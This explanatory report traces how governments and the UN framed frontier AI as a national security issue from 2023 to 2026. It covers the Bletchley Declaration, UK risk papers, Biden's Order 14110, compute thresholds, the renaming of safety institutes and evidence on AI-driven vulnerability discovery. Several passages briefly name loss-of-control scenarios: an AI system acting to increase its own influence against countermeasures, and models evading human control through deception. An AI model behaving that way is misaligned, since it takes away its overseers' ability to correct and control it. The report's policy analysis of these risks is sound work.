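# Frontier AI as a national security concern: how governments and the United Nations have framed the risks of advanced AI since 2023

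## What does it mean to call frontier AI a national security concern?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the systems that companies build on them. Since 2023, governments and the United Nations have increasingly described these models as a matter of national and international security, alongside cyber attacks, biological weapons and rivalry between states. Describing an issue as a threat to a state's safety or survival is called a security framing. It has practical effects because it implies how the issue should be handled and by whom, for example by an intelligence agency rather than a ministry of industry.

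### What counts as frontier AI

The official definition of frontier AI dates to November 2023, when 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published. The declaration counts general-purpose models as frontier AI if they "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The capabilities needed to meet this definition change as AI advances, so anyone writing a rule about frontier AI needs a more fixed threshold.

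Some governments have used computing power to decide which models count as frontier AI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, the total number of basic arithmetic operations used to train a model. Regulators can apply such a threshold before training starts, but it is only a proxy for what the finished model can do. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), instead relies on a classified test of cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency uses the test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Testing abilities is a more direct way to assess the danger, but outsiders cannot check what threshold the test uses.

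The term "frontier AI" mostly excludes powerful but specialised systems. The UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper* (2023) left out AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, because it cannot perform a wide enough variety of tasks. This exclusion was a choice about what to examine first, and the UK government conceded in its *AI Safety Summit introduction* that nobody could know how narrow or general the riskiest future systems would be.

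One reason to single out frontier AI is its generality. The same model can help a hospital write software and help a criminal break into the hospital, so a government can't deal with the danger by banning one type of product. Another reason is that few companies can build such models. Belfield estimated that five to ten companies matter worldwide, which makes oversight look feasible. A third reason is the speed of change. The signatories at Bletchley cited a "rapid and uncertain rate of change" and abilities that people do not fully understand and so find hard to predict.

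The argument based on the small number of developers is the weakest of these. Belfield said it depends on progress continuing to require enormous computing power, and he accepted that better algorithms or training spread across many sites would weaken it. Open-weight models, whose makers publish the trained model for anyone to run, also weaken it. According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, some of these models now come close to the leading closed systems on cyber benchmarks.

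### Four claims that official texts run together

A minister who calls frontier AI a national security concern may mean any of four things. These require different remedies, some of which work against each other.

**Misuse** is the concern that hostile people may use a model to do harm that they could not do as well without it. In his June 2026 order, Trump told the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting "anyone who utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer without authorization". Because a person is responsible for the harm, the remedies include criminal law, limits on who may use the strongest versions, safeguards that make a model refuse harmful requests, and repairs to the computers under attack.

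**Loss of control** is the risk that an AI system acts outside its authorised limits while people cannot reliably stop or correct it. The Bletchley Declaration lists "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" alongside misuse. Prosecution is of little use when nobody intended the harm. The signatories looked to developers to test and evaluate their systems for safety and to be open about their plans for managing dangerous abilities.

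**Rivalry** is the concern that another state may gain an advantage in AI, by doing its own work or stealing someone else's. Trump's order made it US policy "to protect American ingenuity and intellectual property from exploitation and theft by adversaries". Governments with this concern guard model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model), impose export controls on technology and try to build AI faster than their rivals.

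Frontier AI can be a national security concern because a country may depend on technology that someone else can withhold. On 12 June 2026, according to RUSI, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the American developer Anthropic to "suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by any foreign national". Anthropic ended up suspending access to these models, its latest, for all customers. A government that could lose access this way will think about second suppliers, domestic models and technological sovereignty, which is the ability to obtain and control the technology it needs without another state's permission.

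A remedy for one danger can worsen another. Open-weight models ease dependence because nobody can withdraw a model that a country already runs on its own machines, but that also means nobody can withdraw it from a criminal. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) argues that racing a rival could make states less cautious and agreements harder to reach, which would aggravate any problem of control. It also gives an example of one measure that serves two interests, in which the United States makes its companies guard model weights against China and so keeps them from terrorists too. Calling a measure "for security" therefore doesn't show which of the four dangers it reduces, or whether it worsens another.

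### How an issue becomes a security issue

Scholars of international relations call the process securitisation. The standard account is the 1998 book by Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde, *Security*, a founding text of what became known as the Copenhagen School. An issue may start outside politics altogether, or it may be an ordinary political matter, which officials handle through debate, budgets and law. Securitisation lifts it out of those ordinary procedures. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) sets out the steps:

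1. A speaker with authority, such as a minister or a general, declares that something faces a threat to its very existence.
2. The threatened thing, or "referent object", must have an accepted claim to survival. Usually it is the state, but it can be an economy, a national identity or the climate.
3. An audience accepts the claim. Until that happens there is only a "securitising move", and such moves can fail.
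4. Acceptance gives the authorities licence for exceptional measures, such as secrecy, special powers or force, which they could not have justified in normal politics.

The first step is a "speech act", a statement that changes the world as well as describing it, as when someone names a ship. It depends heavily on the audience, but the review article *‘Securitization’ revisited* collects complaints that the theory's founders barely explained who the audience is, or how a researcher would know that it had agreed. Audiences can also disagree with each other. In 2003 British Prime Minister Tony Blair won Parliament's consent to the invasion of Iraq without winning over the public. An executive order on AI needs no vote in advance, so the relevant audience is even harder to identify.

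Scholars who apply securitisation theory take no position on whether the threat is real. Critical Legal Thinking compares road accidents with terrorism: the accidents kill many more people each year, but governments used terrorism to justify mass surveillance and war. The review's own example is George W. Bush, who persuaded most Americans that Saddam Hussein held a stock of usable weapons of mass destruction. A real danger can also go untreated as a security threat, because nobody presents it as one or because the audience is not persuaded. Showing that a government has securitised AI therefore reveals something about politics, but whether its warning is correct has to be judged from evidence about the models themselves.

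Much of the security language used about AI does not claim an emergency. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells examined 25 American texts from government, technical organisations and the press, and separated talk of threats (an adversary, urgency, exceptional action) from talk of risks (diffuse dangers that regulators manage over time). Of the theme labels they assigned to passages in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, 20.32% were "regulation" and 1.60% were "militarization". For the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body, the figures were 3.34% and 10.67%, and its report mentioned China 696 times. A sample of 25 texts can't establish how American officials in general talk about AI, but the contrast between these two documents is large. The study also found that scientific groups more often described humanity as under threat, while security bodies named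 the nation. This difference affects the possible remedies, because states share a danger when humanity is threatened but not when they see each other as the threat.

Dunn Cavelty, a scholar whose work the review discusses, classed the earlier American debate on cyber threats as a failed securitisation because alarming rhetoric led to fairly routine risk management. For AI, the evidence from June 2026 is mixed. Trump's order left participation voluntary and ruled out reading its section on frontier models as authorising compulsory licensing. Ten days later, Lutnick cut off foreign users by letter. RUSI treats both as signs of securitisation, but the term fits the letter much better than the order, although the order's classified threshold is an exception.

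### Resilience and the supply chain

National resilience is a country's ability to withstand and recover from a shock while keeping essential services running. Those services depend on critical national infrastructure, meaning systems such as power, water, health, finance and communications whose failure would do serious harm. As a modest step towards resilience, Trump's order requires federal officials to make cyber defence tools easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to obtain.

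Much of this work is useful whichever of the four claims is right. A hospital that can fall back on paper records is better off whether a criminal attacks, an AI system misbehaves or a foreign supplier switches off a service. Countries without a frontier developer can also do this work. RUSI is concerned that fascination with frontier AI may draw attention away from basics such as secure logins and protection against phishing.

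Dependence is easier to follow as a set of layers, each of which rests on the one before:

- **Chips:** the specialised processors that train and run AI models.
- **Data centres:** the buildings that house and connect the chips in very large numbers.
- **Power:** Belfield projected in 2024 that a training run in 2030 could need 5 gigawatts, about the demand of a city of a million people, if past trends continued.
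- **Models:** the product of training. Whoever holds the weights can run the model, provided they also have enough chips and electricity.
- **Access:** the permission to use a model that someone else hosts. Users of a closed model never hold its weights; they send requests to computers that the developer or a partner controls.

Chips, data centres and electricity are together called "compute". Belfield found that many steps in the compute supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. A government that hosts one of those few companies has leverage over other countries, which depend on what that company supplies.

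The measures also differ in how quickly they take effect. A ban on chip exports limits what a country can build next year, but the chips already in its data centres keep working. Withdrawing access to a model takes effect immediately, as Anthropic's customers found in June 2026.

### The two UN bodies

Warnings "from the United Nations" can come from bodies with very different powers. In the General Assembly, each of the 193 member states has one vote. Important questions, including recommendations on peace and security, need a two-thirds majority of those voting, and other questions need a simple majority. The Assembly's resolutions carry political weight, but outside the UN's internal affairs, such as its budget, they do not bind states.

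The Security Council has 15 members, five of them permanent: China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States. A substantive decision needs nine votes and fails if any permanent member votes against it. Under the UN Charter, all member states must carry out the Council's decisions, which can include sanctions or the use of force. Council debates and briefings create no such duty. The United States and China, home to the leading AI developers, can each veto any binding measure.

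### Telling whether the framing moved policy

Governments that warn about AI often go on to regulate or fund it, but the warning did not necessarily cause the measure. Three tests help check whether it did, and the June 2026 order is a convenient case to apply them to.

For a framing to explain a measure, it has to come first, and the measure should not already have been under way. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reported that the White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May, so whatever officials heard in the last days before 2 June can't account for most of the order's content.

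Another test is whether the legal text gives national security as a reason. Trump's order clearly meets this test because it refers to "new national security considerations", and most of its instructions concern cyber defence. But a stated reason is weak evidence of motive when officials know that citing security is persuasive, and when the same text also praises light regulation and "global AI dominance".

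The hardest test is to rule out other explanations, such as a new model, an incident or commercial interest. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a client briefing from a Washington advisory firm, describes the final order as a "scaled-back version" of the May draft, which is hard to reconcile with Lennett's "nearly identical". According to BGR, Trump rejected the draft hours before the planned signing, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. If that account is right, security concerns may explain why an order was issued, while something else explains why it requires so little of companies.

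Company behaviour also needs careful interpretation. A developer that withholds a model on security grounds may be responding to government, but OpenAI was already releasing GPT-2 in stages in 2019, citing the risk of disinformation. RUSI adds that giving the US government early access can help a company win public contracts, so a firm may have a business reason to cooperate even if it thinks official warnings are exaggerated.

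## How did governments come to see it that way between 2023 and 2025?

Britain and the United States issued the most detailed early warnings about frontier AI. Their first papers covered biased hiring software, job losses and fake news as well as security threats such as chemical weapons. By mid-2025 both governments had narrowed their attention to dangers such as weapons and hacking, and both had removed the word "safety" from the names of their AI testing institutes.

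### AI in Britain's National Risk Register

The August 2023 edition of the UK government's *National Risk Register* covers 89 risks that could seriously harm the country, from pandemics to the failure of the electricity grid. Officials described a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each risk and scored its likelihood and impact from 1 to 5. Cyber attacks on infrastructure, for example, scored 3 for impact, with a 5–25% chance of happening within two years.

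AI received no score because officials scored only acute risks, which are events that call for an emergency response. They left chronic risks, which weaken a country over a longer period, to a separate process that they were still setting up. A short passage on AI appears among the chronic risks, near climate change and antimicrobial resistance. The passage, which doesn't mention weapons, gives as examples of harm more misinformation and disinformation, and a loss of economic competitiveness if Britain handles the technology badly.

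Journalists read the UK's August 2023 risk register in opposite ways. *UK officially labels AI as chronic risk* (Digital Watch) reported that Britain now classed AI as a long-term threat to national security, while *Climate change dropped from government risk register* (Owen, 2023) reported that the government had dropped AI along with other chronic risks. Both are partly right, because the government named AI as a risk it was examining, with possible chronic and acute effects, but did not assess either kind. The classified assessment behind the register dates from autumn 2022, around the time OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the lack of a score for AI is weak evidence of what officials thought by August 2023. AI got its own entry two years later, in the UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*.

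### The British papers of October 2023

On 26 October 2023, six days before Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak gave a speech on the dangers of AI and published a three-part report. One part drew on intelligence assessments, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*. This was the UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, which deals with AI that creates text, images and other content. The analysts who wrote it used a probability yardstick, in which each verbal label stands for a range of percentages. That makes it unusually easy to see how sure they were:

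| Judgement about the period to 2025 | Label | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI will help less skilled attackers do things they could not do before | Almost certain | 95–100% |
| The need for physical supplies will still hinder sophisticated physical attacks by terrorists | Almost certain | 95–100% |
| Criminals will adopt the technology as fast as the general population | Highly likely | 80–90% |
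| Physical risks will rise as AI enters infrastructure | Likely | 55–75% |
| AI will speed up work in fields such as quantum computing and biotechnology | Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| AI will fully automate computer hacking | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Open models will overtake the leading commercial ones | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |

The analysts ranked digital risks, such as hacking, fraud and child sexual abuse images, as the most likely and the most damaging. They expected the manipulation of voters and societies to become just as serious by 2025. They were more cautious about weapons because, although a model could assemble knowledge about chemical, biological or radiological attacks, an attacker would still have to obtain components and equipment and learn practical skills that are hard to pick up from text. They noted that those obstacles were already shrinking and that AI could speed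 this up.

They left out military uses of AI. They defined safety and security as the protection, wellbeing and autonomy of "civil society and the population", whereas most security documents put the state first. They also listed public anxiety as a problem in its own right, because a frightened public might reject a useful technology.

The UK government's discussion paper on frontier AI, another part of the report, is longer and more tentative. It opens with a notice that it does not represent government policy. Officials grouped the dangers as societal harms, misuse and loss of control, and recorded disagreement under most headings.

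Officials wrote that experts disagreed about the size of the biological weapons risk, and that studies had not yet controlled for what a person could do with an ordinary web search. This meant nobody had properly measured uplift, which is how much more successful a person is at a harmful task with AI than without it. Officials were more confident about hacking, and thought AI was likely to make existing cyber risks significantly worse, although the models of 2023 gave attackers limited help because they often produced false information.

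Officials described two ways in which people might lose control of AI. People could hand over one decision after another because AI makes them better or more cheaply, until taking the decisions back becomes too difficult. Or an AI system could act to increase its own influence, but only if it were both disposed to do so and able to overcome countermeasures. Officials judged that the systems of 2023 were not capable enough to pose a significant risk, and they called catastrophic loss of control "hypothetical and hotly disputed".

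Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, used these qualified findings to argue for state action. He placed loss of control among the "most unlikely but extreme cases" and told people not to lose sleep over it. But he thought governments had to check the companies' work, partly because developers were competing to build the best models quickest and partly because "only governments can properly assess the risks to national security". He did not want new laws yet because he doubted that anyone could write sensible ones for something so poorly understood. Instead, he announced an AI Safety Institute (AISI) to build expertise inside the government. The institute made an existing taskforce on frontier AI permanent, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*.

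Experts cited in Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* objected that the government was focusing too much on speculative catastrophes and neglecting harms that AI was already causing. This is a fair criticism of the speech, which has only a few words on bias and misinformation, but less fair of the discussion paper, where officials wrote at length about biased decisions in recruitment, lending and healthcare.

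### What China and the United States both signed

Britain had already taken AI to the UN Security Council in July 2023, and Sunak also wanted China to attend the Bletchley summit. He argued that any serious strategy for AI had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers. China attended, and both China and the United States joined the Bletchley Declaration of 1 November.

The signatories wrote of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberate or unintentional, and were especially concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and the amplification of disinformation. They also listed privacy, bias, fairness and human rights. In the text published by the UK government, they describe only a "potential" for catastrophe, do not estimate its likelihood, and never use the phrase "national security".

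That omission probably made agreement easier. The United States and China could agree that AI might endanger people everywhere without either admitting to being a threat to the other. The signatories also made only modest commitments, promising to study the risks together and to build policies suited to their own circumstances and laws.

The next day a smaller group discussed testing new models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the governments as Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States, plus the European Union. Ten technology companies and AI developers joined them, all from North America or Europe. China, which had shared in the public warning, was not part of this plan to inspect the models.

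### How Order 14110 used a national security law

On 30 October 2023, two days before the summit opened, US President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Most of its eight guiding principles concern things like competition, workers, civil rights, consumers and privacy. But Biden used the Defense Production Act to impose the order's strongest demands on frontier developers. Congress passed this law in 1950, at the start of the Korean War, so that presidents could direct industry for national defence.

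Biden told the Commerce Secretary to use the Act to require reports from any company developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defines this as a broadly capable model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. It gives three examples of such tasks:

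- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful cyber attacks by finding and exploiting weaknesses automatically;
- evading human control or oversight through deception.

In October 2023, the American government treated loss of control as a security risk in a legal text, the same week that British officials called the risk hotly disputed. The text counted a model as dual-use even if its maker had added safeguards against dangerous uses, which makes sense if the worry is that someone will remove the safeguards or steal the weights.

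Companies had to tell the government about current and planned training, and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers. They also had to report who held the model weights, how the weights were guarded, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power.

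The order gave officials information but no power to license or block models, so a company could report alarming test results and still release its model. In 2024, Belfield imagined that such reports might lead to a system of advance approval for training and release, but that would have been a much larger step.

In the same order, Biden used a separate emergency law on foreign economic threats to have the Commerce Secretary propose rules requiring US cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models with potential for cyber attacks. The concern was partly rivalry, because a state or criminal group without enough chips at home could otherwise train a dangerous model in an American data centre.

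Some lawyers thought the main reporting rule was illegal. A policy brief from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, argued that presidents had used the Defense Production Act for tangible crises of supply and production, and that Biden was stretching it into a power to regulate AI. The order's wording lends this some support. Biden justified the reports as a way to ensure the "continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI", which sounds like an attempt to fit safety testing into a law about supplies. His successor revoked the order before any court settled the question.

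The choice of law also makes Biden's motive harder to judge. The order's list of weapons suggests he believed that frontier AI threatened national security, but he had a practical reason to say so whether or not he believed it, because he could use the Act without asking Congress for a new law.

### Why officials counted operations

The definition of a dual-use model was hard to apply in advance because a company cannot know for certain what a model will be able to do until it has trained it. Biden therefore added a simpler rule that applied until the Commerce Department worked out a better one. Companies had to report any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or more than 10<sup>23</sup> if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. They also had to report any computing cluster in a single data centre that could theoretically perform 10<sup>20</sup>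 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would take about 12 days to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

Belfield explains that regulating dangerous abilities would be more direct, but governments often learn of these only after training or even after release, when a thief may already have copied the model. A company can estimate its compute in advance. The threshold also spared almost everyone, because only a few companies could exceed it, and each only once or twice a year. Belfield puts the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, at about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a fifth of the threshold.

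According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Order 14110 was the first real-world example of a compute threshold. Others soon followed with different numbers. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* notes that the EU chose 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the order's figure. California's legislature passed a bill that combined 10<sup>26</sup> operations with a training cost of at least $100 million, but the governor vetoed it. No experiment had shown that danger begins at any of these figures. In KSL's *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous*, people who had helped write the rules admitted this and called the thresholds an imperfect starting point.

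The investor Ben Horowitz, whom KSL also quotes, asked what would happen if a model needed 10<sup>26</sup> operations to cure cancer. Under Biden's order, the developer could have continued as long as it filed reports, so his objection applies better to a threshold that triggers a ban.

A harder problem, which British officials had pointed out in their discussion paper, is that better prompts, tools and extra training on selected data could greatly improve a finished model with little extra compute. Setting a separate limit for biological data, a thousand times lower, also acknowledged that a fairly small model can be dangerous if it specialises in the wrong subject. Still, the threshold was a reasonable way to decide which companies should talk to the government first.

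### Stronger warnings and softer promises in 2024

In March 2024 Gladstone AI, a small American company, published *Defense in Depth*, a report that the US State Department had commissioned. The report warned that advanced AI could, in the worst case, threaten human survival. It urged Congress to outlaw training models with more than a certain amount of compute, create a new agency to oversee the largest models, and consider banning the publication of powerful models' weights.

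News reports often presented this as a government warning, but it is better read as advice that the government paid for and mostly did not take. The report carried a notice that it did not reflect the views of the State Department. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told *Time* magazine that the government was very unlikely to adopt a ban on training. He pointed out that the government's policy was to use compute thresholds to demand more openness from companies. The report's evidence was also difficult to check, because it relied partly on interviews with unnamed employees of AI companies.

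Governments preferred voluntary promises. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, agreed to publish frameworks describing how they would manage severe risks. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they would set themselves. Companies could set lenient limits, but the promises at least gave outsiders something to hold them to.

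Biden's National Security Memorandum of 24 October 2024, which Order 14110 had called for, brought AI fully into the work of the security agencies. The US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department had set up in its standards agency, became the main contact for companies that volunteered their models for testing. Biden assigned classified tests for cyber dangers to the National Security Agency and those for nuclear dangers to the Department of Energy. He also told intelligence agencies to watch for foreign attempts to steal from or sabotage the American AI industry.

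The memorandum also aimed to get the military and intelligence agencies using AI faster. The White House issued a companion framework that set limits on this use, including a ban on removing humans from decisions about launching nuclear weapons. In these documents, frontier AI is both a danger to national security and a tool for protecting it. An agency that wants to use a model quickly may find it awkward to report the model's faults.

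Competition with other countries was already part of this policy. The United States had restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022. In a January 2025 order, days before leaving office, Biden wrote that the government must keep the country competitive in the global economy. According to the text in the Federal Register (2025), the related aim of a fair and open AI market, in which small developers can innovate, came from both Order 14110 and the memorandum. President Trump did not introduce the idea of American leadership in AI, though he would talk about it far more bluntly.

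### The end of Order 14110

Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* attributes the revocation to Order 14148, which cancelled a long list of Biden policies. *Anthropic's Mythos Recall and the White House's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) attributes it to Order 14179, an AI order that Trump signed three days later. The first account fits the dates better. In Order 14179, Trump set out a replacement policy of American dominance in AI and told officials to review what agencies had done under Order 14110.

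The clearest loss when Trump cancelled the earlier order was companies' duty to report training runs and test results. Hendrix argues that Trump discarded tools designed to reveal the risks that alarmed his own officials in 2026. The Congressional Research Service finds that some tasks in Trump's 2026 order on frontier models resemble tasks in the order he had cancelled, which is good evidence that the need for them returned. It is much less certain that the old reports would have given officials enough warning, since companies would still have been reporting on tests they ran themselves.

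The change of government is enough to explain the revocation, and no new finding about AI models prompted it. Trump had promised it during his campaign, and Order 14148 also cancelled dozens of measures unrelated to technology.

### Paris

France hosted the next summit in Paris in February 2025, renaming it the AI Action Summit and widening its focus to include innovation and economic opportunity. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI. In RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh writes that groups working on security threats had to hold their sessions in nearby hotels, and that a new international scientific report on AI safety was confined to a back room. He had hoped that Paris would continue the work begun at Bletchley, and his disappointment shows in his account, though these details are specific.

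US Vice President JD Vance told the delegates, "I am not here to talk about AI safety." He criticised countries that wanted to burden AI companies with regulation and presented the United States as the preferred partner for those that wanted to move faster. According to a *Times* report that Ó hÉigeartaigh cites, American negotiators had already insisted that the final statement leave out existential risk, the environmental impact of AI and the United Nations.

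The United States, which had the most advanced AI companies, still refused to sign the statement. Ó hÉigeartaigh reports wide speculation that the statement's language on diversity and inclusion was part of the reason. China signed, but Britain, which had hosted the Bletchley summit fifteen months earlier, did not. The British government's reasons had little in common with Vance's speech. It said that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not do enough on "harder questions around national security".

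### Two institutes change their names

On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit ended, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, keeping the abbreviation AISI. Technology Secretary Peter Kyle said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not concentrate on bias or freedom of speech. It would gain a team on criminal misuse, run jointly with the Home Office, and work more closely with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the defence ministry's research arm.

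This was narrower than the remit Sunak had promised in 2023, when he said the institute would study everything from biased or misleading output to the gravest dangers. Kyle nevertheless insisted that the institute's work would not change. That could be true if AISI had been doing little work on bias to begin with, in which case the new name mainly described what it was already doing. The timing suggests that ministers may also have been thinking of Washington, where "safety" had become an unpopular word, although they didn't give that as a reason.

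Kyle's examples were mostly about criminals and attackers, but the institute's remit still included loss of control, so "security" covered more than protection against hostile people. Ó hÉigeartaigh quotes Kyle as saying that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic" and that governments must avoid it at all costs.

The most pointed objection came from the AI Now Institute, an American research group that is often critical of the AI industry. Its chief AI scientist, Khlaaf (2025), saw the partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign that Britain was turning its attention to military and intelligence uses of frontier AI. She considered such uses a danger to national security in themselves, because hackers can exploit weaknesses in frontier models and adversaries may be able to extract sensitive training data. She feared that "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" in the name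 of security would give these systems official approval before they were ready. She wanted the kind of independent evaluation used for safety-critical equipment, kept separate from partnerships with industry.

Kyle's reasons do not address this, because he explained which misuse of AI the institute would study, while Khlaaf was asking who would judge whether AI is fit for defence work. She may have read too much into the partnership, since defence scientists are also experts in chemical and biological weapons and could help to test models for those dangers. But her point about independence is strong. Sunak boasted in 2023 that AI companies trusted Britain with "privileged access to their models", and an institute that depends on such trust has a reason to avoid offending the companies it examines.

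On 3 June 2025, the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, but he gave the renamed body a remit largely about national security. It would make voluntary agreements with companies and test their models for demonstrable dangers, especially those involving cyber attacks, biology and chemical weapons. It would also examine foreign models for hidden flaws and argue against foreign rules that the administration considered burdensome to American companies.

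| | Dropped or played down | Added | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, February 2025 | Bias and freedom of speech | A criminal misuse team with the Home Office; closer work with defence scientists | Tests for cyber, chemical and biological dangers; research on loss of control |
| CAISI, June 2025 | Safety as the stated purpose | Tests of foreign models for hidden flaws; opposition to burdensome foreign rules | Voluntary agreements with companies; tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers |

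Both institutes changed their names but kept similar tests, and the tests matter more. Sunak's Conservative government and the Labour government that followed both wanted officials to check whether models could help with weapons or hacking, as did the Biden and Trump administrations. Their agreement makes it harder to dismiss the concern as the project of one party or one group of advisers, though it doesn't prove that the danger is large.

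The institutes' new tasks have less in common. Britain added crime, which any government can treat as a shared problem. The United States added competition with foreign models and foreign regulators. This gives CAISI a possible conflict of interest, because an agency meant to help American companies win has less reason to publicise flaws in their products than in Chinese ones.

### The AI Action Plan

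The White House published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, on 23 July 2025. Most of it is about speeding up innovation, building data centres and power supplies, and selling American technology to allies. The administration wanted to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the government's main guide to AI risk. It also encouraged open-weight models, partly so that the rest of the world would build on American ones.

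The AI Action Plan also asked CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, working with other agencies that have relevant expertise. It called for better screening of customers who order synthetic DNA, to make it harder to build biological weapons with AI's help. It also proposed research into how AI systems work internally and how people can control them. Official concern about dangerous models had therefore continued after Vance's speech, less than six months earlier. But the plan did not propose that companies be required to report to the government, as they had been under Order 14110.

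The meaning of "national security" had also shifted. In 2023 Biden wrote that irresponsible use of AI could "pose risks to national security", and he required developers to disclose what they were building. In December 2025 Trump signed *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an order against state AI laws. It begins with the claim that American leadership in AI will promote "national and economic security and dominance across many domains". If the country's security depends on that leadership, a law that slows American developers looks like a security problem, even when its purpose is to make their models safer.

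## How good is the evidence on cyber attacks?

In 2026 the heads of security agencies and central banks repeatedly warned that AI was changing hacking. Concern rose sharply in April, when Anthropic revealed Claude Mythos Preview, a model it kept from the public for fear that hostile people would use it to hack. There is strong public evidence that such models find software flaws far faster than people do, but much less evidence that attackers have used them to break into well-defended systems.

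### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Much hacking starts with a vulnerability, a mistake in software that lets an outsider do something its makers never intended. An attacker writes code to exploit the mistake, and the maker writes a patch that everyone who runs the software then has to install. Publishing a patch also shows attackers where the mistake was, so anyone slow to install it may be in more danger than before. By May 2025, the time between a vulnerability's disclosure and its exploitation had already shrunk to days, according to *UK critical systems at increased risk from 'digital divide'*, from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ. The NCSC's analysts thought AI would almost certainly shorten that time further.

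The best evidence on finding flaws comes from organisations that had early access to the new models. Officials collected several cases in the July edition of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026):

- Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to identify 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities in open-source software by 22 May 2026.
- Mozilla fixed 423 bugs in its Firefox browser in one month, about 20 times its normal rate.
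- Palo Alto Networks, a security company, covered 26 publicly recorded vulnerabilities in its May update, compared with fewer than five in a usual month. It credited AI models with most of the findings.
- A frontier model found old flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system whose makers specialise in security, and in FFmpeg, a heavily tested software library.

Anthropic's number needs the most caution because it counts unconfirmed candidates. By the same date, the company had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities, about 7% of the total, to the people who maintain the software. The rest may be unreported because checking takes a long time or because many are false alarms, and the totals don't show which. Mozilla's number is better evidence because it counts bugs that engineers fixed, which are unlikely to be false alarms. The European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the EU's financial system,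 reached a similar view in *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026). It had limited data on real-world use, but found the available evidence consistent and judged many of the flaws to be serious.

Whether attackers or defenders gain more from this depends on how long each flaw stays open after somebody finds it. The Bank of England says that in that time, a defender's staff must confirm that the flaw is real, judge how much it matters, work out which systems contain it, and assign it to the right team. That team must then fix it, test the fix and install it without breaking anything. An attacker needs only one overlooked flaw. If models are much better at finding and exploiting flaws than at helping with this slow repair process, attackers benefit more.

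Repairing systems faster is also risky, because a rushed patch can crash the system it was meant to protect. A bank could then suffer an outage without being attacked. The Bank's officials expected more errors of this kind in every scenario they considered, including the one where defenders stay ahead of attackers.

For now, defenders have one real advantage because they got the best models first. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to some governments and to technology firms such as Apple and Microsoft. Developers also try to block harmful requests to the models they sell. The Bank expected these restrictions to delay misuse but not prevent it. Attackers can get around safeguards, hijack a legitimate account or steal a model. Open-weight models may also be only four to eight months behind the best closed ones.

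### What cutting repairs to eight days achieves

On 12 October 2026 Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, gave a rare figure for how quickly the government fixes identified weaknesses. Infosecurity Magazine quotes him as saying that a central monitoring service had helped cut the time from 50 days to eight.

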